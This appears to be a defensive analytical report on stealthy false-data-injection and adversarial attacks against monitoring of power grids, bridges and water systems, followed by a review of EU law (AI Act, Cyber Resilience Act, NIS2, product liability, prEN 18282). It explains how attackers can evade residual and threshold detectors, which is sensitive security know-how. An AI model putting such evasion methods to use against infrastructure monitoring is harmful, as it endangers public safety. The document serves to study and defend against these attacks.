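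A regulator could easily check the rank condition. The owner submits H and the list of protected sensors, and anyone who computes the rank will get the same result. Checking that the sensors are protected is harder, because the theorem assumes that the attacker cannot change their readings in any way. Authenticating a sensor's messages does not meet this assumption, because someone can still tamper with what the sensor measures.

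### Attackers with an imperfect model

An attacker may not need the exact H. *Targeted False Data Injection Attack against DC State Estimation without Line Parameters* (2021) describes an attack that estimates the missing electrical properties of the lines. The estimated matrix differs from the true one by some error ΔH, so the false readings leave a trace of about ΔH·c, which shrinks as the estimate improves. The paper reports a high success rate even for large false values. If the grid has only as many independent measurements as unknowns, some state fits any set of readings exactly, so the residual test cannot detect the attack however bad the estimate is.

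The linear model is an approximation, and Liu and colleagues warned that their attacks might have limited effect on large grids, where the true equations are noticeably nonlinear. However, *Cyber Risk Analysis of Combined Data Attacks Against Power System State Estimation* (2017) cites a test in which attacks calculated with the linear model got past the bad-data detection of a real control-system test bed that used the full nonlinear equations.

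### From the grid to a monitored bridge

Suppose strain gauges on a bridge measure the loads on its deck. While the steel stays elastic and the movements are small, strain is proportional to load, so a finite-element model supplies a matrix H that relates the two, and the grid result applies. An attacker who adds Hc to the gauge readings can make a 50-tonne lorry look like a 40-tonne one. An owner who estimates the remaining fatigue life from the recorded loads would then keep the bridge in service too long.

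Hiding damage is harder, because the false signal has to change with the loads on the bridge. If cracking has turned H into a different matrix H_d, the true readings are H_d·x + e, and the attacker has to add (H − H_d)x to make the bridge look sound. A fixed error that worked for one lorry will be wrong for the next. The attacker needs to follow the traffic and know how the bridge behaves both with and without the damage. A supplier with access to the live data and the finite-element model might manage this, but an outsider with a laptop connected to one cable probably would not.

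Bridges behave nonlinearly in several other ways. A crack may open under one lorry and stay closed under a lighter one, and a worn bearing may stick until the force on it is large enough to free it. Natural frequencies vary with the square root of stiffness, so halving the percentage loss in stiffness approximates the percentage fall in frequency only for small losses. For a 50% loss it gives 25%, while the actual fall is 29%. An attacker who relied on this linear rule would leave a discrepancy of about four percentage points.

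Nonlinearity can hinder a careless attacker, but it does not prevent an undetected attack. If the readings follow a nonlinear model, z = h(x) + e, the attacker can add h(x + c) − h(x), and the altered readings are then exactly what the model predicts for the false state x + c. To calculate this change, the attacker must know the current state as well as the model, whereas on a linear system the measurement matrix is enough.

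### Measuring the harm below the threshold

Protecting enough sensors rules out attacks that leave no residual, but not those that leave a small one. In the pipe example, suppose the alarm threshold is 0.5. An attacker who controls only sensor 1 can add 0.86 to its reading, which produces a residual just under 0.5 and shifts the estimate of x₁ by 0.57. Liu and colleagues calculated the largest error such an attack can cause for any given set of meters. This error is proportional to the room left under the threshold, so a lower threshold does help against these attacks.

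*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) evaluates detectors against an attacker who knows the physical model, the statistical test and the threshold, and always stays just below that threshold. If the operator lowers the threshold, the attacker weakens the attack to stay below it. The usual detection rate can't distinguish between detectors here, because it is zero for all of them by definition. The paper instead measures harm as how far per minute an undetected attacker can push a quantity such as the acidity of the water, and plots this against the average time between false alarms.

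Experiments on a water-treatment test bed show why testing a detector only against fixed attacks is misleading. A simple linear model of the water's acidity, combined with a test that adds up deviations over time, caught every attack in the initial trials. The researchers then adapted their attacks to avoid detection. Against a more detailed linear model, the attacker could drive the pH below 5, acidic enough to damage membranes and pipes, in under three minutes without raising an alarm. Against the best nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes, so the better model delayed the attack but did not prevent it.

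The choice of statistical test mattered too. A stateless test compares each residual with the threshold and then forgets it, so the attacker can be wrong by the full threshold τ at every step. A stateful test keeps a running total:

S_{k+1} = max(0, S_k + |r_k| − δ)

Here r_k is the residual at step k, and δ is an allowance that keeps the total near zero in normal operation. The alarm sounds when S exceeds τ. Once an attacker has raised S to τ, each further step can deviate by no more than δ without setting off the alarm.

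Urbina and colleagues tried both tests on a tank that overflowed once the true level was 0.3 metres above the falsified reading. The stateless test prevented a spill only when its threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. The stateful test prevented it with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms, or about eight a day. A control room might tolerate that, but a bridge owner who has to send an engineer each time would not. Most of the earlier detectors the researchers surveyed were stateless.

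They also used recordings from a large American water facility to compare models of single signals with models of pairs that usually move together. The paired models left less room for an attacker who controlled only one of the two signals.

For asset management, the equivalent figure would be the largest loss of stiffness or pipe wall thickness that an attacker could hide from a detector with a stated false-alarm rate. A regulator could set a maximum for this figure. For detectors as simple as these, laboratories can calculate the largest undetected deviation at each step from the test's formula, so two laboratories should get similar answers. The rule would have to state how long the attack lasts, because deterioration takes years and an attacker hiding it can work slowly.

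### Weather, and the Z24 bridge

On a real bridge, the threshold has to allow for the weather. During most of a year of monitoring before the 1998 damage tests, the Z24 bridge's lowest natural frequencies varied by more than 10% without any damage. Much of the change came in frost, when the asphalt on the deck hardened and made the whole bridge stiffer.

A 10% fall in frequency corresponds to a loss of 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the overall stiffness. If an owner set one threshold wide enough for the whole year, the bridge could lose that much stiffness on a frosty day and still be within the normal range, even without an attacker. Local damage is harder to detect, because a crack that badly weakens a few metres of one girder hardly changes the stiffness of the whole bridge. The frequencies may move by much less than they do between a cold morning and a warm afternoon.

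Owners can narrow the band by predicting the frequency for the measured temperature. If this reduces the unexplained variation enough to allow a threshold of 2%, an attacker could hide a loss of only about 4% of the overall stiffness. But the check now depends on the thermometer. Someone who makes it read too warm in winter lowers the predicted frequency, so a drop in frequency caused by damage will look like the effect of mild weather. Comparing several thermometers in different parts of the deck with the local weather station would make this harder. The correction also needs data from all seasons, so a monitoring system installed in spring cannot support a tight threshold before its first winter.

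### The arithmetic of two checks

The case for redundancy usually rests on a multiplication. If a neural network misses 5% of damaged structures and a finite-element check misses 5%, the two together should miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or one in 400 instead of one in 20. This is correct only if the failures are independent. In general,

P(both miss) = P(network misses) × P(physics misses, given that the network missed)

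If the physical check misses half of the cases that the network misses, the combined miss rate is 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%, ten times the 0.25% calculated by multiplying the two miss rates. If it misses all of them, it adds nothing and the combined rate is 5%.

The network and the finite-element check can fail together when they rely on the same sensors. An attacker who replaces the accelerometer signals with those of a healthy bridge defeats both. They can also share a data logger, a clock or a contractor's password. Less obviously, developers may train the network on damage simulated with the same finite-element model that later serves as the check. If that model treats a seized bearing as free, both will give wrong results even without an attack.

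Deliberate attacks also make the 5% figure unreliable, because it is the rate at which a check misses ordinary damage. An attacker looks for a case that both checks miss rather than drawing one at random. Urbina and colleagues describe an extreme case for industrial plants, in which an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can keep the residual at zero while driving the plant to an unsafe state.

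A second check is still worth having if an attacker needs separate access to defeat it, as when the tilt sensors are on a different network from the strain gauges. An owner who claims the benefit of two checks should therefore list everything the checks share, and an inspector can verify that list without understanding either model.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model of one particular structure that software keeps updating with measurements from that structure. This makes it attractive as a check, because a finite-element model built from the design drawings seldom matches the bridge as it stands. However, updating also makes gradual damage harder to detect. Suppose damage lowers a natural frequency by 1% a month and the software refits the twin every month. The difference between the measured and predicted frequency never reaches an alarm threshold of 2%, yet after a year the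 frequency has fallen by 11% and the structure has lost about a fifth of its stiffness. The loss does appear in the twin's fitted values, so the owner has to compare those with a fixed baseline as well as monitoring the residual. An attacker who falsifies temperatures or traffic loads could cause the software to attribute the falling frequency to those conditions instead of damage.

Tests of digital twins or physics-informed networks against adaptive attackers appear to be rare, at least for bridges and pipes. *Digital Immune Systems for Civil Infrastructure* (Smarsly, 2026) treats the structure and its monitoring system as one system to protect, and calls for redundancy and validation in both sensing and data processing. The paper illustrates its architecture with a scenario based on an existing test set-up, but does not report an attack on a working system.

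Experiments on power grids are further along, but they concern a different kind of model. Sánchez Collado (2026), in *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, describes adversarial attacks on learned models as a refined, adaptive form of false data injection. His experiments on realistic test beds found that tools for explaining a model's decisions also help an attacker, because they reveal which inputs matter most. He also evaluated a defence that spreads this importance across more inputs, and he reports a significant gain in robustness. But that defence protects intrusion-detection software, so the result provides little evidence about a physical model that checks sensor readings. Until someone publishes an adaptive attack on a digital twin, an owner has no good reason to assume that a twin would resist one better than state estimation did.

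### Moving targets and separately wired sensors

One defence against an attacker who knows the physics is to keep the physics secret. Bi and Zhang (2014) proposed protecting state estimation with covert information about the network instead of securing the meters. Another is a moving-target defence, in which the operator keeps changing the system so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. In the pipe example, suppose the operator could alter the system so that sensor 3 should read x₁ + 1.5x₂. The previously hidden attack (0, 1, 1) would then leave a residual of 0.24, but the attack (1, 0, 1) would stay hidden because the coefficient of x₁ has not changed. The operator therefore has to change the parts of the system that an attack relies on, by enough to push the residual over the threshold, and faster than the attacker can estimate the new values from the data.

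Some grids have equipment that can alter the electrical properties of a line in this way. A bridge owner cannot alter the bridge's stiffness every week but can choose the load. A lorry of known weight crossing at an unannounced time should produce the strains predicted by the finite-element model, and a replayed recording of last month's traffic will not contain them. An attacker who watches the live data and has a good model could still scale the response so that the bridge looks healthy.

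*Sensor Scheduling-Based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks* (Obata, Kobayashi and Yamashita, 2022) proposes randomly choosing which sensors to use in the estimate. This can expose an attacker who prepared for one particular selection. But at least in the linear model, it cannot detect a complete attack of the form a = Hc, because any selection of the altered readings still satisfies the equations.

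A sensor's noise can also help reveal an attack. CPS-VO, an online library of research on cyber-physical systems, lists an experiment on two water test beds in which software recognised many individual sensors by their noise with over 90% accuracy. The software also detected attacks designed to evade statistical detectors. This method should work best when the attacker replaces the whole signal, because adding a slow drift to genuine readings leaves much of the noise in place. An attacker who knows about the method could also try to imitate the noise.

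Separately wired sensors are the defence that depends least on what the attacker knows. If they meet the rank condition, even an attacker with a perfect model and full control of the main system cannot produce a consistent false state, although small errors below the threshold remain possible. These sensors need their own cables, power supply and data logger, and preferably a different contractor. Together they must determine every quantity the owner wants to rely on, so an owner who tracks the stiffness of five parts of a bridge needs at least five independent protected measurements. Bobba and colleagues also considered measuring some of the unknown quantities directly and independently. On a bridge, a surveyor could do this by measuring the sag of the deck, and physical inspection also provides an independent check.

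All of this costs money, and a second system loses most of its value if someone later connects it to the first for convenience. An inspector can test for such a connection in an afternoon by switching off the main monitoring system and checking whether the second one still records the next lorry.

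## The EU AI Act: which monitoring systems it covers and what it demands

The EU AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems to take measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate. A pressure monitor at a large water utility will usually be high-risk. It is debatable whether a damage classifier on a road bridge is high-risk, and a track-inspection camera is almost entirely exempt from the duty. Where the duty applies, suppliers choose the test and assess the result themselves.

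The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Omnibus redefined the key term "safety component" and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the amendment left the core requirements unchanged.

### Article 15 and what it leaves open

Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The organisation that uses the system, such as a water utility, is the deployer.

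Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. It uses "robustness" more narrowly than researchers do, to mean resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies (paragraph 4), which the provider may achieve through redundancy such as a backup system. Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks under cybersecurity and requires the provider to take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components) and adversarial examples.

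This wording covers both the altered readings on the Los Alamos frame and the poisoned training data in the plate experiment. But Article 15 specifies no perturbation budget, level of attacker access or minimum robust accuracy, and it does not mention adaptive attackers. The defended classifier for the model bridge kept 81.08% accuracy under one attack and 25.22% under another. A provider could report the higher figure and call it appropriate without clearly contradicting Article 15.

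Other articles limit this freedom a little. Article 9 requires the provider to set metrics and thresholds in advance and test the system against them before sale, but the provider may set low thresholds. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, so a buyer can at least ask which attacks the provider tried. Article 8 refers to the generally acknowledged state of the art. A regulator could therefore argue that testing only with fixed attacks is inadequate, because by 2020 nearly all researchers proposing defences had begun to report adaptive tests. No court has yet considered that argument.

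Paragraph 5 also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". That phrase may not cover a contractor with a valid password or an owner who wants to postpone a closure. The sentence on poisoning and adversarial examples does not repeat the phrase, so a court could read it as covering insiders too. It offers little protection against a supplier that plants a backdoor, because the supplier is then both the attacker and the provider responsible for preventing the attack.

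### How a monitoring system becomes high-risk

A system can become high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers safety components of products regulated by the EU laws in Annex I, if an outside body must assess those products. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that annex lists safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but it does not list railways.

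Since the Omnibus, a component counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers them. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by SRD Rechtsanwälte, calls these the purpose-based and consequence-based routes, and notes that the consequence-based route can include systems that seem unrelated to safety. A new paragraph excludes systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency, but the next paragraph includes them if their failure would endanger health and safety.

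Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect its physical integrity or people's safety but that it does not need in order to function. The recital excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. This affects input screening, because the learned detectors on the water networks look for attacks. A detector sold only for that purpose would not be high-risk, and its provider would not have to test it against concealment. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), which summarises the Commission's guidance, places cybersecurity monitoring of energy networks outside the high-risk category. It places the detection of anomalies in grid data inside the category when the purpose is to monitor functions such as load distribution or grid stability. Suppliers of nearly identical detectors could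 therefore have different legal duties because of how they describe their products.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, list six safety functions for infrastructure. One is detecting the need for maintenance or inspection where skipping it may directly endanger the infrastructure and people. The draft also limits the category to systems used by organisations that a member state has designated as critical under a separate directive on resilience. The Act does not state this condition. The Commission derives it from the definition of critical infrastructure, and a court could disagree. If the condition stands, a pressure monitor would not be high-risk at a small utility without that designation, even if a large utility used the same one.

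The general part of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft predates the final wording of the Omnibus. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission intends to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

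Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that do not materially influence a decision. To qualify, a system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a completed human activity, detect departures from past decision patterns, or prepare for a later assessment. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, and must document its reasoning and register the system. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a structure does more than these tasks.

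### A water-pressure monitor

Software that reads a water utility's pressure sensors and reports bursts is high-risk if the utility has been designated as critical. Annex III lists water supply, and Recital 55 gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example of a safety component. The draft guidelines repeat the example for an AI pressure sensor. Such software can protect health as well as property, since a loss of pressure can let contaminated groundwater into the pipes.

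In the European Commission's view, human involvement, such as an engineer reviewing each alarm, does not affect whether a system falls under Annex III, although it can affect whether the Article 6(3) exemption applies.

The answer is less certain for software sold only to reduce the cost of leaks, which its provider could describe as an efficiency tool. But if the utility has no other way to notice a dangerous loss of pressure, the software's failure would endanger health, and the consequence-based route would apply.

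### A damage classifier on a road bridge

It is debatable whether a damage classifier belongs to "road traffic". The Commission relies on a list of essential services that concerns traffic management, including the planning and control of the road network, and a classifier that analyses vibrations does not manage traffic. However, the draft guidelines include a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges and quaysides, because if it failed, a potential collapse could go undetected until it was too late. That reasoning applies at least as well to a damage classifier.

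It is harder to settle whether the classifier is a safety component. The draft lists detecting the need for maintenance as a safety function and gives the example of a system that detects worn parts, which is close to what the classifier does. But in the chapter on roads, the Commission does not count predictive maintenance as a safety component, reasoning that such a tool is only one precaution among several and that the infrastructure can function without it.

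The last part of that reasoning is weak, because under recital 55 a safety component is something the infrastructure can function without. The Commission says so about the system for heavy objects, which it compares to an emergency button. The presence of other safeguards is a better basis for the distinction, and elsewhere in the draft the Commission tells readers to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. On this reading, a classifier on a bridge would probably be high-risk if the owner uses it to postpone inspections or to decide whether the bridge stays open, but probably not if engineers still inspect the bridge on a fixed schedule.

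The Omnibus strengthens the case for including the classifier, because a system whose failure would endanger health and safety now counts as a safety component even if its supplier markets it as an efficiency tool. Recital 55 also supports inclusion, since it names fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres as safety components, although a fire alarm only reports a danger. The classifier therefore shouldn't be excluded on the grounds that the crack endangers people and the classifier merely fails to report it. However, according to William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, the Commission has resisted pressure to read the high-risk category broadly, so the final guidelines may still exclude many classifiers.

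Classification also depends on the intended purpose that the provider states before sale. A provider could write in the manual that the classifier only supplements scheduled inspections, and the owner could later cut those inspections. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A road authority could therefore become legally responsible for the adversarial robustness of a model it did not build. The original supplier must then provide documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that the system must not be made high-risk.

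An owner can avoid much of this uncertainty by making compliance with Article 15 a contractual requirement. The Commission mentions this option for critical organisations that prefer not to reveal their designation. The contract could also name the adaptive attacks that the model must withstand, since the Act does not specify them.

### A track-inspection camera

The East Coast Main Line is in Britain, outside the EU, but a French or German operator could fit similar cameras to its trains. Because Annex III does not list railways, such a camera could be high-risk only as a safety component of a regulated product. The EU's rail interoperability law, listed in Section B of Annex I, requires outside assessment for parts of the rail system.

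Even if the camera met those conditions, Article 15 would not apply to it directly, because Article 2(2) exempts products in Section B from most of the Act, including the requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes certain technical rules under the rail law. The camera would therefore have to withstand adversarial examples only if the Commission wrote that duty into the rail rules.

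The camera may not even be a safety component of the train that carries it, since it inspects the track and the train runs equally well without it. In that case it is not high-risk under either route. Oddly, the Act may require a model that finds cracks in a road bridge to resist adversarial examples, but it places no such duty on the same model when used on a railway bridge.

The Omnibus does add one useful provision, Article 60a, which allows but does not require member states to let suppliers test AI in Section B products under real conditions to check it against Articles 8 to 15. Participating states must remove practical obstacles, including restrictions on access to public infrastructure. A willing rail authority could then place printed patches on a closed section of track and see whether the camera's model still finds the defects.

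### A tool that ranks maintenance jobs

The tool in this example ranks the year's jobs using condition scores, repair costs and traffic figures. If it only helps the owner spend a budget efficiently, it is an optimisation tool, not a safety component. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about a predictive maintenance tool on gas pipelines where the existing safety systems keep working independently.

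Its provider could not rely on the Article 6(3) exemption instead. The draft guidelines do not treat scoring or ranking data as a narrow procedural task, or a specific recommendation as mere preparation. If the ranking alone determines whether an inspector sees a cracked girder this year or in five years, the tool begins to resemble the bridge classifier. An attacker could then delay the girder's inspection by lowering its rank, without tampering with a sensor.

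Suppliers cannot avoid high-risk classification by dividing a product into parts. Where several AI systems jointly influence a decision, the Commission treats them as one. A ranking tool that is sold with a high-risk damage classifier and relies on its scores would probably be high-risk too.

A provider that uses the Article 6(3) exemption has to register its system. A provider that decides its tool is not a safety component appears to have no such duty, so the authorities may never learn that the tool exists.

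### Self-assessment before sale, supervision afterwards

For critical infrastructure, Article 43 lets providers assess their own systems. The provider checks its quality management, technical documentation and development process, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. No outside body attacks the model or reviews the provider's testing. The Omnibus lists the kinds of AI system that outside bodies can seek designation to assess. The list includes biometric systems and products in Section A of Annex I, but not critical infrastructure.

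Self-assessment is cheaper and quicker, and few outside bodies could currently carry out a serious adaptive attack on a vibration classifier. But a provider testing its own product can in good faith choose attacks that are too weak, as happened with many published defences, and it also has a financial incentive not to test thoroughly.

Retraining creates another weakness. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but when a system continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. A pressure monitor that retrains every month on live data could learn from poisoned readings without anyone having to assess it again.

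Article 26 also places duties on the deployer. It must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must monitor the system and, if the system may present a risk, stop using it and notify the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. That may be long enough to investigate a burst main but not corrosion that someone has hidden for years, so an owner should keep the logs much longer.

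The provider must report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 if someone has died. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include grave harm to health, property or the environment. If an engineer discovers falsified accelerometer data before anything happens to the bridge, nobody has to report it under this article. Regulators will therefore learn little from unsuccessful attacks, which are probably more common than successful ones.

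Market surveillance authorities can demand the technical documentation and the training and test data. They can also obtain the source code if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. They may order a provider to correct a system or withdraw it from the market. These powers would allow an authority to run an adaptive test, but the Act does not require one. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of certain systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, but it leaves critical infrastructure to national authorities. Each country will therefore need staff with expertise in both attacking models and infrastructure such as pipes or bridges.

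Breaching these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies and, since the Omnibus, to somewhat larger "small mid-caps". A specialist monitoring firm with a turnover of €10 million would therefore face a fine of at most €300,000, which could be less than the cost of a thorough test. Each member state decides to what extent it fines public bodies, so a road authority may not be fined at all.

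### The delay to December 2027

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply to those listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, which would have raised the cost of compliance. This argument has some force for adversarial robustness. Without a standard, even a careful provider cannot know how much testing is enough, which lets careless providers claim that almost any test is appropriate.

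A fixed delay does not guarantee that the standards will be ready. The Commission had proposed making the start of the duties conditional, but Parliament and the Council both preferred fixed dates, as A&O Shearman (2026) reported during the negotiations. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the final text does not link the dates to the publication of standards and advises companies not to count on another extension. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, providers will face the uncertainty the delay was meant to remove.

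The stronger objection is that the Act will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the deadline. A supplier that has sold one unit before then may keep selling identical units without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include most classifiers on public roads, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, but a monitor at a privately owned water company has no such final date.

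The delay gives suppliers 16 more months to qualify for this exemption, and the exemption may discourage improvements. Adversarial training changes a model throughout, so using it to harden an old product might count as a significant design change. The supplier would then face all the high-risk duties, which it could avoid by leaving the product vulnerable.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Providers can meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software with a data connection. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after those of the AI Act. A high-risk system is deemed to comply with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and the declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The Omnibus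 has inserted a reference to this rule in the AI Act.

The AI Act treats adversarial examples and poisoning as cybersecurity issues, so the shortcut covers them too. But the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act mostly concern conventional security, such as access control, encryption, updates and known vulnerabilities. A monitoring system could meet those conventional requirements and still classify a cracked bridge as sound after a small change to its inputs.

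The condition about Article 15's level of protection should prevent this, and under a recital of the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks in their risk assessment. But Article 15 does not define that level of protection. The shortcut spares the provider a second procedure but does not make the test clearer. Accuracy, and robustness in the narrow sense of paragraph 4, remain separate duties under the AI Act.

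### Operators' security duties and claims after harm

NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of networks and information systems, applies to operators rather than suppliers. It covers medium-sized and large organisations in energy, transport, drinking water and waste water, and critical organisations of any size. Unlike Annex III, it includes railway infrastructure managers. The operator of a track-inspection camera must therefore protect the camera's data, even though the AI Act places no direct duty on the supplier.

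Operators must take proportionate measures, including access control, supply-chain security, backups and procedures for judging whether the measures work. Authenticating sensor messages and separating a second set of sensors from the main network would both fit this list. The directive does not require testing a model against adversarial examples, but an authority could treat an untested model as a risk that the operator failed to manage.

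NIS2 also covers some attacks that the AI Act's incident reporting does not. If an incident has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable damage, the operator must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Falsified bridge data might qualify even if the operator discovers the falsification in time to prevent harm.

The new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for damage caused by defective products, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, almost a year before the high-risk duties apply. If a defective monitoring system contributes to a bridge collapse, injured people can claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence, but they must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The manufacturer's liability is not reduced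 because an attacker also contributed, for example by exploiting a model that was defective because it was easy to fool.

Courts will consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when they decide whether a product is defective, and must presume a defect if the claimant proves a breach of a mandatory safety requirement that protects against the harm suffered. The vagueness of Article 15 makes a breach harder to prove, because victims would have to show that a provider's measures were not "appropriate". But a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. A manufacturer may argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, but that defence should be difficult after more than a decade of research on adversarial examples.

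The directive does not cover damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, so a road authority would need a contract or national law to recover the cost of damage to its bridge. Claims also generally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, and a monitoring system may stay on a bridge longer.

### Applying the four-part test

| Law | Duty-holder | Test with a pass mark | Body that checks | Sanction |
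|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Provider; deployer for use | Provider sets its own | Provider before sale, national authority afterwards | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; withdrawal |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | None for attacks on models | Usually the manufacturer, then national authority | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover; withdrawal |
| NIS2 | Operator | None for attacks on models | National authority | Maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover for essential entities |
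| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer | None; a court judges the safety people may expect | Court, after harm | Compensation |

All four laws assign responsibility and set consequences for failure, but none contains a repeatable test of adversarial robustness. The AI Act comes closest, because it lists the attacks and requires providers to set thresholds in advance. An inspector could verify that a provider had set a threshold, run a test and kept the results, but could not fail the provider for choosing an easy attack without first persuading a court that the choice was inappropriate.

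A harmonised standard could supply the missing test. The European Commission explains that once it has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to conform, and the authorities must prove that it does not comply. This would make Article 15 enforceable if the standard were demanding, but a weak standard would protect providers whose models an adaptive attacker can still fool.

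## The draft European cybersecurity standard for AI, prEN 18282

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires suppliers to take measures against poisoning and adversarial examples but does not specify a test. A draft European standard, prEN 18282, could supply one. Its headings include adversarial testing, acceptance criteria and the attacker's knowledge, but its introduction allows suppliers to use alternative measures that they can justify. The standard was still a draft in late 2026, and work on a separate robustness standard had only recently restarted.

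### From a request to a presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects on which it requested standards for the AI Act, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate items. The request went to CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has met since 2021 and consists of experts from industry, civil society and universities. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not draft the text.

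When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry. Any interested party in a member country can comment, even without belonging to the national standards body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A bridge owner could therefore ask for a test against adaptive attackers. Normally the committee then revises the draft and the members hold a formal vote.

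In October 2025 the two organisations shortened this procedure for the delayed AI standards, aiming to make them available by the end of 2026. If an enquiry is positive and the formal vote is skipped, JTC 21 will deal with the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would also finish six of the most delayed drafts. Skipping the vote saves months, but the first edition may contain weaknesses that commenters have already pointed out.

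After the standard is published, the Commission reviews it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which creates the presumption of conformity for the requirements the standard covers. Suppose an authority attacks a bridge classifier and finds that it labels most recordings from damaged bridges as undamaged. If the supplier followed a cited standard, the authority has to prove that the supplier's measures were inadequate. The attack is good evidence, but the supplier can reply that it ran every test the standard required. A member state can also formally object to the standard, and the Commission may then withdraw the citation.

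Suppliers help write the tests they will later have to pass, so it matters who sits on the committee and what they argue for. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write the requirements itself, as common specifications. It may do this only if it has not cited a suitable standard and does not expect to within a reasonable period. Common specifications also give a presumption of conformity, and a provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission could in principle use them to set a numerical test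 for adversarial robustness without waiting for the committee to agree. It does not appear to have used this power for Article 15.

The first AI Act standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management. Its enquiry began on 30 October 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC. The Commission announced the citation almost a year later, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, notes that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management systems. A supplier can therefore truthfully advertise that it follows a harmonised standard under the AI Act without having tested its model against any attacks.

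### Two drafts, and a change of number

DIN, the German standards institute, published *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German edition of prEN 18282, on 15 May 2026 and accepted comments until 15 July. It dates the start of the project to 5 November 2024. The draft reached its enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date in the project record. CEN-CENELEC planned to publish the final standard on 12 January 2027.

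The outcome of the enquiry is unclear. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page on European standards work, still listed the document as a draft in November 2026, though such pages are often out of date. If prEN 18282 takes as long as EN 18286 did to get from the start of the enquiry to citation, the Commission will cite it in late April 2027, about seven months before the high-risk duties apply to infrastructure. It could easily take longer, because the Commission has more technical detail to review in a standard on attacks than in one on quality management.

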